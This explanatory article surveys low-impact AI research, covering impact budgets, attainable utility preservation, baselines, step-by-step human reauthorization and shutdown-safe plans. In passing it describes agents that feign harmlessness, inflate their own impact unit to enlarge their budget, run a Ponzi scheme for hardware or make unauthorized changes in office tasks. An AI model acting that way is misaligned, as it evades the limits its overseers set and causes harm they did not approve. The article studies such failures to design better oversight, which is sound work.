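# Impact Budgets and Step-by-Step Human Reauthorization for Low-Impact AI Agents

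## Low-impact agents and the proposal to work in approved steps

A low-impact agent is an AI system whose designers try to limit all of its large effects on the world, not only those they have listed as harmful. AI safety researchers proposed the idea as a precaution against capable systems that pursue a slightly wrong goal. The obvious drawback is that an agent allowed to change very little seemingly cannot do anything big. One proposal is to let the agent take on a large project in small steps, with a limit on its impact in each step and a human decision before the next step begins. It is still unclear whether this keeps a long project safe or only delays the failure.

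### How a slightly wrong goal does great damage

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI safety, illustrates the danger with the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which enchanted broomsticks go on filling a cauldron long after it is full. Suppose an agent's score depends only on whether the cauldron is full. After a few buckets, the agent might be only 99 percent sure that it is, since the gauge could be faulty or the cauldron could leak. Another bucket would raise that probability slightly, and another ten thousand would raise it slightly more. The agent keeps pouring because its goal doesn't include the floor, so flooding it doesn't lower the score.

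An agent can cause major disruption without seeking power over anyone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains that a goal covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly makes the agent indifferent to the rest, so it may cause such disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. The paper's example is a robot that knocks over a vase in its path while moving a box across a room. A designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer can foresee every such harm. The chapter on accidental catastrophe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a system can cause this kind of harm without malfunctioning, while doing exactly the task it was given and doing it well.

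Greater ability makes this worse. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, pointed out that a weak AI told to filter spam will sort messages more or less as its owner intends, while a very powerful one could meet the same goal by shutting down the internet. Similarly, an AI told to cure a person's cancer could satisfy the instruction by killing every cell in her body.

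Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) gave the argument a mathematical form in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider agents whose goal scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about, and prove that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed goal of this kind leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Random or simple behavior is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from competence, which developers are trying to increase. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit that goal. To write a safe goal, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. People can reasonably disagree about how closely the real world meets the proof's conditions.

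### The low-impact idea

Around the start of 2012, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explored limiting an AI's impact rather than describing human values ever more fully. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong observed that a ruthless maximizer's goal is the most important fact anyone could know about the future. If an AI is about to tile the universe with smiley faces, for example, it hardly matters who the next US president is. The converse gives a test for reduced impact, since the goal of a reduced-impact AI should not matter much, and a world containing the AI should look much like a world without it. Armstrong hoped for a fairly modest benefit, which was time to correct errors and improve security. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the same idea "domesticity", as Armstrong noted in a follow-up post, *Domesticating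 reduced impact AIs*.

Deciding which effects are bad takes a great deal of knowledge about what people value, and a list of forbidden effects fails as soon as the agent learns to do something nobody listed. Asking for few side effects could be simpler, because the idea might have a simple core that designers could write down or teach. Yudkowsky described this hope but thought nobody yet knew how to state that core.

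Armstrong and Levinstein wrote the agent's overall score as

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. They put a ceiling on u and none on R, so that the agent cannot justify an enormous impact by pointing to an enormous success.

The hard part is calculating R, which requires an *impact measure*, a rule that scores how much an action or plan changes the world or what is still achievable in it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested tracking millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and measuring how much the AI shifts the probabilities of their values. An AI that tried to take over the world would almost certainly disturb some of them. Turner (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, proposed attainable utility preservation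 (AUP), which instead penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals.

A measure of change also needs a *baseline*, the state of the world against which the designer measures the agent's effects. Armstrong and Levinstein used the world in which the AI was never turned on. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) show that the choice of baseline changes the agent's incentives. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent gains by preventing other people from changing anything. If it is the world as it would now be had the agent never acted, the agent gains by undoing its own earlier work, even when undoing it does harm.

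Whether the baseline moves matters most in a project with many stages. A *fixed baseline* stays tied to the start of the whole project, while a *stepwise baseline* moves forward with the agent and represents what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

The idea of low-impact AI drew sharp objections from the start. One commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post predicted that an AI penalized for its impact would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the accidental effects of its own existence and return the world to its expected course. The commenter thought that giving an AI a huge penalty to minimize would likely lead it to exert a lot of power.

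### The complaint that small effects mean small achievements

Even if someone finds a sound measure of impact, there is still the objection that an agent limited to small effects cannot do ambitious work. Armstrong and Levinstein raised this objection to their own proposal, conceding that low impact seems to rule out any significant action. The natural remedy is to start with a very large μ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. They did not think this especially safe, because the designers might make a million small reductions with no result, and the next one could take the agent past useful work to dangerous behavior. There may also be no value of μ at which the agent does useful work with low impact. News that an AI had done anything at all could spread and affect economic policy or the future of AI development. Every action would then have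 a large impact, which the agent could avoid only by doing nothing.

Taylor et al. (2016) described the same problem with an everyday example. An agent that builds a house for its operator changes the operator's life and perhaps career. These changes are part of the house's intended benefit, but an impact measure counts them against the agent just as it counts unwanted effects. The agent might therefore improve its score by building the house and then keeping the operator out of it. Taylor et al. expected the problem to be especially serious for large goals such as curing cancer.

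Alex Turner, who devised AUP, conceded in 2019 that the complaint seemed valid for the time being, with a few qualifications. It didn't trouble Turner, but only because Turner valued the research mainly for clarifying what impact is. That is a good reason to study impact measures, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a large job done.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, in their model, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. This is somewhat reassuring, but the result concerns limits on capability rather than impact, and a designer would still have to find the right amount.

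Armstrong and Levinstein looked for exceptions to the limit, such as exempting the contents of one message from the penalty or splitting a task between two AIs that each act as if the other were switched off. Working in approved steps instead keeps every effect under the limit and has humans repeatedly renew that limit.

### The loop

The scheme runs as follows.

1. The agent proposes a *step*, the stretch of work between two checkpoints. One step may contain many actions.
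2. It acts within an *impact budget*, the most impact it may cause before it must stop.
3. It stops at a *checkpoint*, the point at which humans decide whether it may go on. It gets there by finishing the step or by using up the budget.
4. It reports what it did and what changed.
5. Humans review the report, and ideally the results as well.
6. They grant a new budget, and the agent proposes its next step, or they halt the project.

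*Reauthorization* is the decision to grant a new budget. In the usual form of the scheme, it comes with a *reset*, which returns the count of used impact to zero. These are separate choices, since humans could approve the next step without resetting the count. *Cumulative impact* is the combined effect of all the steps so far, measured from the start of the project, and a reset does not change it.

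This loop combines proposals from different authors. Amodei and colleagues mentioned in passing that a designer might give an agent a limited "budget" of impact. Turner developed the idea, measuring the budget in units no larger than the impact of making about one paperclip. In Turner's version, the impact calculation restarts automatically in each "epoch", a long period that the designer fixes in advance, and no human has to approve the restart. Turner also advised starting with a small budget and increasing it slowly, so that the agent's impact surprises nobody, and stopping as soon as the system is intelligent enough to be useful.

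The idea of human approval comes from other work. Taylor et al. suggested that a system should ask its operator about possible effects, so that it can avoid the unwanted ones and go ahead with the tolerable ones. They also discussed Paul Christiano's "approval-directed" agents, which do what a trusted human would approve of after time to consider, and his suggestion that a system produce a report alongside each action to help an overseer judge it. Yudkowsky suggested that even an impact measure too crude to govern an agent might be used to rank a plan's effects by size, so that the operators hear about every large one.

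*AI Agents Need Permission Budgets, Not Superpowers* (2026), an anonymous blog post about office software, comes closest to describing the whole loop in one place. It proposes limiting how many actions with side effects an agent can take per task, and risky actions such as moving money or deleting things would use up more of the budget. When the budget runs out, the agent has to pause and request approval with a compact summary. The post is an opinion piece. Its sequence is the same, but its budget counts actions, weighted by risk, while the safety researchers want to measure change in the world.

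Parts of the loop are already in use. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval gates", which block some actions, let low-risk ones through and send the rest to a human. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has five levels of permission, from asking before anything dangerous to never asking. Such gates check actions one at a time and keep no running total. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) proposes keeping a running total for a whole fleet of agents, counting the part of each effect that nobody can undo. In Mohammadi's controlled study, checks on single effects let the fleet exceed its owner's risk limit by up to 48 times, even though every check worked correctly.

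### Two hundred steps

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a country asks a low-impact agent to rebuild its electricity distribution, meaning the substations, local lines and control software that bring power to homes and businesses. Engineers divide the project into 200 steps and give each step a budget of one unit of impact. We assume for now that they have a way to measure impact in these units.

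In the first step, the agent might replace the control software in one town's substations. Later steps might reroute the lines in a valley, close a control room where staff used to switch circuits by hand, or rewrite the rules that determine which districts lose power first in a shortage. After each step, the agent stops and reports, and a review board grants another unit of impact or halts the work. If the project runs to its end, the board will have reauthorized the agent 199 times and the country will have the new electricity system it asked for, but the count of used impact will never have exceeded one unit.

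Marklund and colleagues use a similar case, in which a coding agent maintains the software behind a utility's grid. They observe that an agent acting at random would be unlikely to do much harm there, because getting even one code change accepted takes significant competence. An agent that has passed 199 reviews has shown that competence.

There are two views about where such a project ends up. The first is that the checkpoints keep the total damage at a safe level, because no single step can do more than one unit of damage and the board sees the results of each step before allowing another. The board can therefore halt a project that is heading the wrong way while most of the old network still works.

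On the second, the checkpoints only slow the growth of cumulative impact. The country may end up, one acceptable step at a time, with a system that the board would have refused if it had seen the whole plan on the first day. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues more generally that single actions are harmless, but that nobody can be certain a sequence of thousands or millions of optimized actions is harmless too. A passage in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, a page on Turner's website, calls it wishful thinking to expect that people would not let things gradually go badly wrong, given how wars and slow environmental disasters come about.

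## How the budget for one step is set

In the electricity example, each step gets one unit of impact. The engineers would have to know what one unit is and why a step should get one rather than ten. AI safety researchers have partly answered both questions, mostly for very simple agents, but they disagree about whether anyone could rely on the resulting number.

### A price or a cap

In Armstrong and Levinstein's formula U = u − μR, each unit of impact R takes μ points off the task score u. If u runs from 0 to 1 and μ is 0.1, a plan with 3 units of impact loses 0.3 points. A plan with more than 10 units loses more than the maximum task score, so the agent does better by doing nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that this weight generally also has to convert units, because an impact measure and a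 task score may use different scales.

Designers can set a hard cap instead. If B is the impact budget, the two rules are:

- Cap: choose the plan with the highest u among those whose impact is at most B.
- Price: choose the plan with the highest value of u − impact/B.

The price rule is Armstrong and Levinstein's formula with μ equal to 1/B, so a larger budget means a lighter penalty.

The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the agent can replace a town's substation software carefully, scoring 0.80 with 0.2 units of impact, or quickly, scoring 0.81 with 0.9 units. Under a cap of one unit, both plans are allowed and the agent takes the quick one, because it gains nothing by leaving budget unused. Under the price rule, the careful plan scores 0.60 and the quick one −0.09. As long as task scores stay between 0 and 1, the price rule is stricter, because it excludes everything above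 the cap and also stops the agent from using most of its budget for a tiny improvement.

### Measuring impact in paperclips

Turner's 2018 design for attainable utility preservation (AUP) supplies both an impact measure and a unit. The agent has a list of other goals besides its task. For each one, it estimates how well it could do if it took a certain action and then pursued that goal, and how well it could do if it did nothing first. The penalty is the average size of the difference:

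Penalty(a) = average over all goals g of |Q_g(a) − Q_g(nothing)|

Here Q_g(a) is the best result the agent could expect on goal g after action a. In the theoretical version, the list contains every goal a computer program could express, with more weight on simpler ones. A real system would have to use a short list.

The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. An agent that turns the planet into paperclips uses up material that almost any other goal would need, so it becomes less able to achieve those goals. If it acquires money or computing power instead, it becomes more able to achieve them, which is also penalized. Turner proved that, with the full list of goals, an agent cannot change its prospects on its own task without changing them on at least one other goal, so every useful action incurs some penalty.

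The penalties for a plan's actions add up. If the plan is to open a door, cross a room and sit down, the agent compares opening the door with waiting, then crossing the room with waiting at the open door, and so on. No penalty is negative, so the agent cannot regain budget by undoing earlier actions.

To fix the unit, Turner imagined a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. The agent calculates the penalty for sending that signal, and the result is the ImpactUnit. The designers then allow N of these units, and the agent scores a plan as follows:

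score = u − (sum of penalties) / (N × ImpactUnit)

The budget B is N × ImpactUnit. Since u can't exceed 1, the agent never takes an action whose penalty is greater than B. The design also counts past impact against later plans until the count restarts.

An agent that could inflate the unit would enlarge its own budget. Turner therefore added a penalty of 1.01, slightly more than a perfect task score, for any action that the agent expects to raise the unit. The designers can also set the unit to the smallest nonzero value among 50 similar small actions, and keep the lowest value the agent has calculated. If the unit is zero, every action receives the 1.01 penalty and the agent stops.

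Turner worked through a small example in which N is 1 and the ImpactUnit is 0.5. An agent stands beside a bucket of paint. It can knock over the bucket, which paints the next square, or walk through a one-way door into a closet. Its task is to paint the square. The list has four equally weighted goals: a painted square, an unpainted square, being in the closet and being outside it.

| Action | Goals it puts out of reach | Penalty | Penalty ÷ budget | Task score | Final score |
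|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knock over the paint | Unpainted square | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Enter the closet | Painted square, being outside | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent knocks over the paint and then does nothing. This result depends heavily on the budget. If the ImpactUnit were 0.25, painting would score 0, the same as doing nothing, and with any smaller unit the agent would leave the bucket alone. The entire penalty for painting comes from the effect the designers asked for, because the square is no longer unpainted. Likewise, the new network in the electricity project would use up some of the budget even if the agent caused no accidents.

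### Starting small and raising the budget

Turner advises starting small and stopping early. Nobody knows how many paperclips' worth of impact it takes to replace a town's substation software, so following this advice means setting the budget at about one paperclip and raising it by one paperclip at a time. A tiny budget lets an agent with a bad goal do only a little harm, even if the agent is pretending to be harmless, as it might for a while with a large budget.

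Diminishing returns are another reason to stop early. Turner compared mowing a lawn, which pays $20 for one hour, with a newspaper route that pays $45 for four hours. The route averages $11.25 an hour, but someone who values an hour of free time at $10 should still mow the lawn, because the route's three extra hours bring in only $25, or about $8.33 each. Turner proved that impact budgets also have diminishing returns under the price rule. As the budget grows, the agent first takes the options that make the most progress per unit of impact, and each further unit adds less progress on the task.

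The danger is that a catastrophic plan might become the agent's best option before the operators find a useful one, or soon after. Turner calls a set of plans "α-buffered" if no catastrophe can become the best option until the budget is at least 1 + α times the size at which the agent will choose a reasonable plan. This is guaranteed if

(impact of the smallest catastrophe) / (impact of the largest reasonable plan) ≥ (1 + α) / (spread of task scores among reasonable plans)

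In Turner's example, catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of reasonable plans, and the scores of the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3. The condition then holds with α = 2.

To see why, let the largest reasonable plan have an impact of 1 unit. The best reasonable plan scores at least 0.3 points more than any plan too poor to count as reasonable, and has at most 1 unit more impact. It therefore beats all the poor plans once the budget reaches 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A catastrophe has an impact of at least 10 units and can gain at most 1 point, so it can't beat doing nothing until the budget reaches 10, about three times the budget the reasonable plan needs.

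The criterion requires only two estimates, not a list of every possible plan. Turner admitted that the argument for a figure such as 10 would still be informal, but preferred it to a vague feeling that the penalty was probably severe enough. The guarantee is also relative and doesn't ensure that a budget of 1 is safe, so the operators have to begin with something as small as a paperclip.

### Whether there is a safe range to find

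Armstrong and Levinstein warned that as a designer lowers the penalty's weight, the agent might jump straight from doing nothing to being dangerous. Lindner and colleagues add that lowering the weight in fixed steps might cause that jump every time, and that other common ways of tuning such settings have the same weakness.

Part of this problem comes from which parameter designers adjust. If they lower μ from 0.02 to 0.01, the budget doubles from 50 to 100, and another step of the same size takes μ to zero and removes the limit. Raising N by one paperclip at a time avoids these jumps. With a 2-buffer, small increases can't skip the safe range, because the first catastrophe needs three times the budget. But if catastrophes had only twice the impact of reasonable plans, a catastrophe might become the best option at a budget of 2, before any reasonable plan was sure to win. Smaller steps wouldn't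 help then, because there might be no safe budget at which the agent was useful. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether an impact measure can assign catastrophes enough more impact than reasonable plans.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, raised the separate problem that people will be greedy when they increase N. Once a team's agent becomes useful at one budget, the team will wonder what it could do with a little more. Turner agreed that the scheme invites this abuse, but knew of no automatic way to find the lowest workable and safe level without building in human values. Turner also thought an adjustable N was better than a design without one, where nobody would know beforehand how much impact the agent would tolerate. Turner liked that an adjustable N let people learn from experiment.

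This is a good argument for making the budget adjustable, but it does little about the temptation to keep raising it. Turner acknowledged that nobody knows which new plans the next increase will allow until they try it. The benefits of a larger budget usually appear at once, while the added risk may not show for a long time.

Mohammadi simulated a fleet of purchasing agents whose owner could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses. A sudden price alert sometimes prompted all the agents to try to buy at once. With a budget equal to the owner's tolerance, the fleet made all its routine purchases before the alert but only 14 percent of those attempted in the rush. Doubling the budget allowed more of the rush purchases, but losses then exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs, and a manager who saw only the other runs would think the increase had worked.

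### The same budget in more capable hands

A budget doesn't limit how much an agent can achieve. Turner considered an AUP agent that suddenly gained a solar system's worth of computing hardware. Its impact budget would stay roughly the same because the agent keeps recalculating the unit. But the agent might make several times as many paperclips by using that budget more efficiently.

This is welcome if the agent's goal is good, but if the goal is slightly wrong, a more capable agent can also do more of the wrong thing per unit. In the electricity project, a budget the engineers have tested with one model may therefore not suit its successor. Replacing the model halfway through the 200 steps would be a reason to go back to a small budget, even if the old model had passed every review.

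Turner expected AUP to be less reliable in less intelligent agents, which may not understand how their abilities to achieve different goals are connected. Such an agent might not realize that controlling a switching center would help with many other goals, so it would calculate too small a penalty for taking the center over.

### Why the number is hard to trust

Everything an agent does changes the world physically, if only because its processor heats the air and permanently alters how the air moves. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for their approach. A purely physical measure would count the difference if the US president's atoms were slightly to the left of where they would have been, even though this hardly matters. A long list of random goals for AUP might not help, because most of them could be about arrangements of air molecules.

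Small changes can also grow into large ones. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this should still count as low impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such an election. They propose counting only the changes that someone could have predicted. But an agent that isn't penalized for unpredictable effects may have a reason to cause them.

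The problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent with a powerful physics simulator can foresee more of the detailed consequences of ordinary actions, so even moving around incurs a large penalty. A heavy penalty makes the agent stand still, while one light enough to let it move may not prevent real damage. The agent needs to predict side effects in order to avoid them, so making it worse at prediction is not a good remedy. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of different outcomes, averaged over all the other disturbances in the world, instead of comparing two exact histories. In 2021 they knew of no one who had implemented this.

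Even a measure that ignored air molecules could rank important changes wrongly. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. Given a choice between a reaction that releases a small amount of toxic waste and one that releases a larger amount of harmless oxygen, the AI would choose the toxic one. No penalty setting fixes this, since a high one would shut down the plant and a low one would risk poisoning the neighborhood. A similar problem arises when an action matters only because of how people feel about it. Pouring away a bucket of water is trivial unless the water had sentimental value to someone, but the physical effects are the same either way.

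Comparing each action with doing nothing can also be misleading. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Similarly, if an agent had already taken over the switching of a power network and doing nothing would cause a blackout, keeping the lights on would count as a large impact.

A badly chosen list of goals can also make AUP measure no impact. Suppose every goal on the list concerns intact vases and flowerpots, and the agent starts in a room where all of them are broken beyond repair. Nothing the agent does can change its ability to achieve those goals, so every action has a penalty of zero. Turner's proof that every useful action has a penalty above zero doesn't apply to such a short list.

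Rohin Shah, who has followed this research closely, doubted in 2019 that any impact measure could at once be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the AI useful. Perhaps the requirement to drop is independence from human values, since a measure that includes some human judgment could still be worth having if it were easier to specify than everything people care about.

### Prices set by hand

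Developers of today's agents generally take this approach. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts an action as having side effects only if it changes something on an agreed list, such as financial ledgers, databases, legal commitments or security permissions, and the agent can't immediately and freely reverse the change. Air molecules are not on the list, so changes to them don't count. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the people running the system assign each resource a "blast radius" between 0 and 1 before the agent starts. The system adds up these numbers as the agent works and checks the total against a ceiling. Many other tools have only rough labels. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. The protocol lets a tool's provider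 label the tool "read-only" or "destructive," but these labels are only advisory.

Assigning a penalty to each effect on a list is practical, and the engineers could draw up the list for the substations in a few weeks. But an effect that nobody listed doesn't count against the budget, which brings back the weakness that low-impact AI was supposed to avoid.

Mohammadi tested what happens when the prices are wrong. When the system charged half the correct price, losses exceeded the owner's limit in 32 percent of runs, with no sign of a problem in the system's own records. At four times the correct price, the agents completed only 5 percent of the proposed business by value, which any manager would notice. Mohammadi concludes that designers should err on the side of charging too much.

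### What researchers have tested

The first tests of AUP used gridworlds, simple games on a small board. For example, Turner's agent had to reach a goal without breaking a vase or pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck forever. In another game, it had to leave its own off switch alone. A version of AUP that planned ahead with a simulator did well, but a version that learned by trial and error had trouble with some of the games. Each world had only dozens of states and one side effect per level. Turner accepted that this was a very easy test, though the results supported the basic idea.

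*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test environment. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules, and an agent can disturb a pattern just by coming near it. Ordinary agents performed their tasks well but caused large side effects.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then trained AUP agents on four SafeLife tasks. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which did not affect its task score. The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same learning method without an impact penalty.

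| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build gray cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build gray cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

AUP needed only one additional goal, which a neural network had generated from random exploration. Turner and colleagues got good results with a final penalty weight of 0.1 and more cautious behavior at 0.5, but at still higher weights the agent stopped moving entirely. In this game, then, there was a useful range of weights that limited damage while still letting the agent act. But the worst the agent could do was damage some green cells, so the experiment couldn't show how far those weights were from allowing a real catastrophe.

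Tests on language-model agents began later, and most of them define impact more narrowly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of runs. The rate was 5.5 percent for the best model and 25.9 percent for the worst, although the two completed similar shares of the tasks. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The test compares each change with a list of permitted ones and doesn't measure how much harm the change does, so engineers can't use the results to decide how large a budget should be.

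Penalties for specific kinds of harm do seem to work, though they can make agents less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favors for one team that damaged the work of another. When the researchers penalized such damage, the share of harmful outcomes among favors designed as traps fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The agents also granted fewer favors, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5 percent. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents with penalties for breaking rules, such as changing something without reading it first. In one benchmark, this reduced harmful actions about sixfold without lowering the success rate, but the small model in that test rarely completed the tasks with or without the penalties.

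Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, came closer to AUP. They had a panel of small language models score each action that a stronger model was considering. The penalty was the total difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious alternative. They adjusted the penalty's weight after every action instead of fixing it in advance. In one of their two main tests, a text adventure game in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others, the target was one violation in ten actions. Each violation raised the weight by 0.09, and each clean action lowered it by 0.01.

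| Setting | Ethical violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With the loosest target, the agent earned about as much as it did with no penalty and committed about 40% fewer violations. In the other test, which involved coding, weaker models also kept a stronger model close to the chosen limits.

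This avoids guessing the right weight, but someone still has to choose an acceptable failure rate, and the system has to find out soon after each action whether it did harm. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after something has gone wrong. In the electricity project, a brief outage in one town could make the agent more careful with the next town, but the adjustment would come too late if the first serious mistake brought down the whole network.

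## How a large goal is divided into small steps

A budget for one step is of little use unless the project can be divided into pieces that fit within it. To produce a large effect, one agent can work through the pieces in sequence, as in the electricity project, or several agents can each supply a part that does almost nothing without the others. Armstrong's design with several agents shows most clearly how dividing the work affects its impact.

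### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein imagined an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the planet would have an enormous impact. They therefore divided the job between two AIs, one giving the laser's x-coordinate and the other its y-coordinate. Each AI's score counts only the possible worlds in which the other AI is off.

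The x-AI's calculation goes like this:

1. It considers only worlds in which the y-AI is off.
2. Nobody supplies the correct y-coordinate in those worlds, so the laser misses whatever the x-coordinate is.
3. Giving the correct x-coordinate therefore changes almost nothing, and the impact penalty is close to zero.
4. The task score rewards a correct x-coordinate, so the AI gives it.

The y-AI makes the same calculation with the roles reversed. In reality both AIs are on, so the laser gets two correct coordinates and deflects the asteroid.

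Neither AI has to believe anything false. The x-AI can be almost certain that the y-AI is on, as long as there is a tiny chance that it isn't. The designers could ensure this chance exists by sending each start signal through an unstable gas that very rarely blocks it. The x-AI's score then depends entirely on that unlikely case.

Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the design still prevents the usual disasters. If the x-AI escaped and took over the world, the impact would be huge even with the y-AI off, so the penalty would apply in full. But the penalties don't cover harm that needs both coordinates. For example, the correct aim might send the beam through a crewed space station on its way to the asteroid. In the worlds that each AI counts, the other coordinate is wrong and the beam probably misses the station too, so neither AI's penalty includes the crew.

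A reader of an early version found another gap. Each AI considers only worlds where the asteroid hits the Earth, so a scheme that would do its damage after that looks harmless. For example, the AI might start a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware and recruit only people who wouldn't ask for their money back before the asteroid hits.

Turner has said that under a good measure, the combined impact of several low-impact agents should not exceed the sum of their budgets. The asteroid design works only by breaking this rule, since two impacts, each near zero, combine to save a planet. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact in the same way without anyone intending it.

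Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article, describes an accidental case that Armstrong was also the first to notice. Two AIs share a task, and if either fails, the other does all of it. Each compares its work with doing nothing, finds that its partner would have done the same work anyway, and concludes that its own impact is almost zero. An agent might even build its own backup in one round, and both would then judge themselves harmless in the next. The engineers in the electricity project would therefore need to be careful about keeping a second agent on standby.

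### Why the AIs must not see each other

The asteroid design works when each AI only outputs a number. If the AIs are mobile robots, each will soon notice that the other is active. Each robot's score still counts only the worlds in which the other is off, so it has to find a complicated explanation for what it sees, such as an elaborate hoax. Armstrong and Levinstein say the robots' behavior then becomes undefined, and they probably won't act as low-impact laser aimers.

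To get around this, they considered having an AI work out general rules of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", on the assumption that its partner is off, and then build a robot that follows the same rules when its partner is on. But a rule that is harmless when the partner is off can be terrible when it is on. Their example is the concept "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on", which counts as low impact under the assumption. They found no easy way to tell a computer which concepts are artificial, though this one looks artificial to a person.

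Armstrong also tried allowing only concepts whose probability changes by less than a factor of 100 when the other AI turns out to be on. Aiming the laser correctly might cut the chance of an asteroid strike by a factor of about 10, so the robots could still do their job. However, the limit would also allow a fiftyfold increase in the chance of nuclear war. Armstrong was unsure whether the idea was sound.

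This rules out the design for most practical work. Agents rebuilding different parts of an electricity network, for example, would detect one another as soon as the voltage changed. Engineers must instead use a single agent that does the steps in order and knows what has already happened.

### Dividing the work may not divide the impact

Suppose a single agent aims the laser in two steps, and its impact is measured against a stepwise baseline. It first enters the x-coordinate, which has almost no effect. It then enters the y-coordinate, which saves the planet because the x-coordinate is already correct. The work is split evenly, but nearly all the impact comes from the second step, so taking that step would exceed the agent's budget.

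A project divides properly only if it passes two tests. Let w₀ be the world at the start and wₖ the world after k steps, and let B be the budget for each step. For every step k:

- the impact of going from wₖ₋₁ to wₖ is at most B
- wₖ stays safe if the agent never does anything again.

The asteroid job fails the first test. The second test is necessary because humans may refuse at any checkpoint, and they can only really do so if it is safe to leave the world as it is at that point.

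### Every stopping point has to be safe

Turner's 2018 list of requirements for impact measures includes being "shutdown-safe", which means penalizing any plan that would have a high impact if someone disabled the agent partway through. Turner's example is juggling bombs. A skilled juggler who finishes the act has changed nothing, so a measure based only on completed plans would rate it low-impact, even though nobody could safely interrupt it. Turner no longer endorses the list as a way of grading impact measures, but an agent that nobody can safely switch off is still a problem for anyone relying on checkpoints.

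Turner built this requirement into AUP. When the agent compares an action with doing nothing, it assumes it will do nothing for a long time after the action. If the action leaves bombs in the air, they land during that time and the penalty is large. *Towards a New Impact Measure* tested this with *Beware of Dog*, a small game in which the agent had to reach a goal without running over a dog. The AUP agent that planned ahead stayed out of the dog's path until near the end of its plan, when it no longer risked a penalty for stopping there. The version that learned by trial and error could compare the results of waiting for only one move.

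Switching off the agent may not stop the effects of its earlier actions. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, imagined an AI that paints a car pink by building tiny machines that copy themselves. If the operators switch off the AI halfway through, the machines keep going. Yudkowsky's remedy is an abort button that the AI plans for from the beginning, so that all the machines, including the copies, destroy themselves on command. The half-finished job and the abort together should then have very little impact.

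The same problem arises when an agent delegates work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking every sub-process that an agent has started or handed to other agents, so that overseers can stop them all. It also recommends a safe way to resume if the interruption turns out to be unnecessary.

Aborting also uses budget, because AUP doesn't restore budget when the agent undoes an action. Suppose the agent has a budget of 1 unit, and disconnecting an old power line uses 0.6 units, as does reconnecting it. If the agent disconnects the line and then finds a fault in the new one, it has only 0.4 units left, which is too little to reconnect the old line. When going back uses as much budget as going forward, the agent should never use more than half its budget moving away from the last safe state. Otherwise it could run out of budget and stop in the middle of a dangerous operation.

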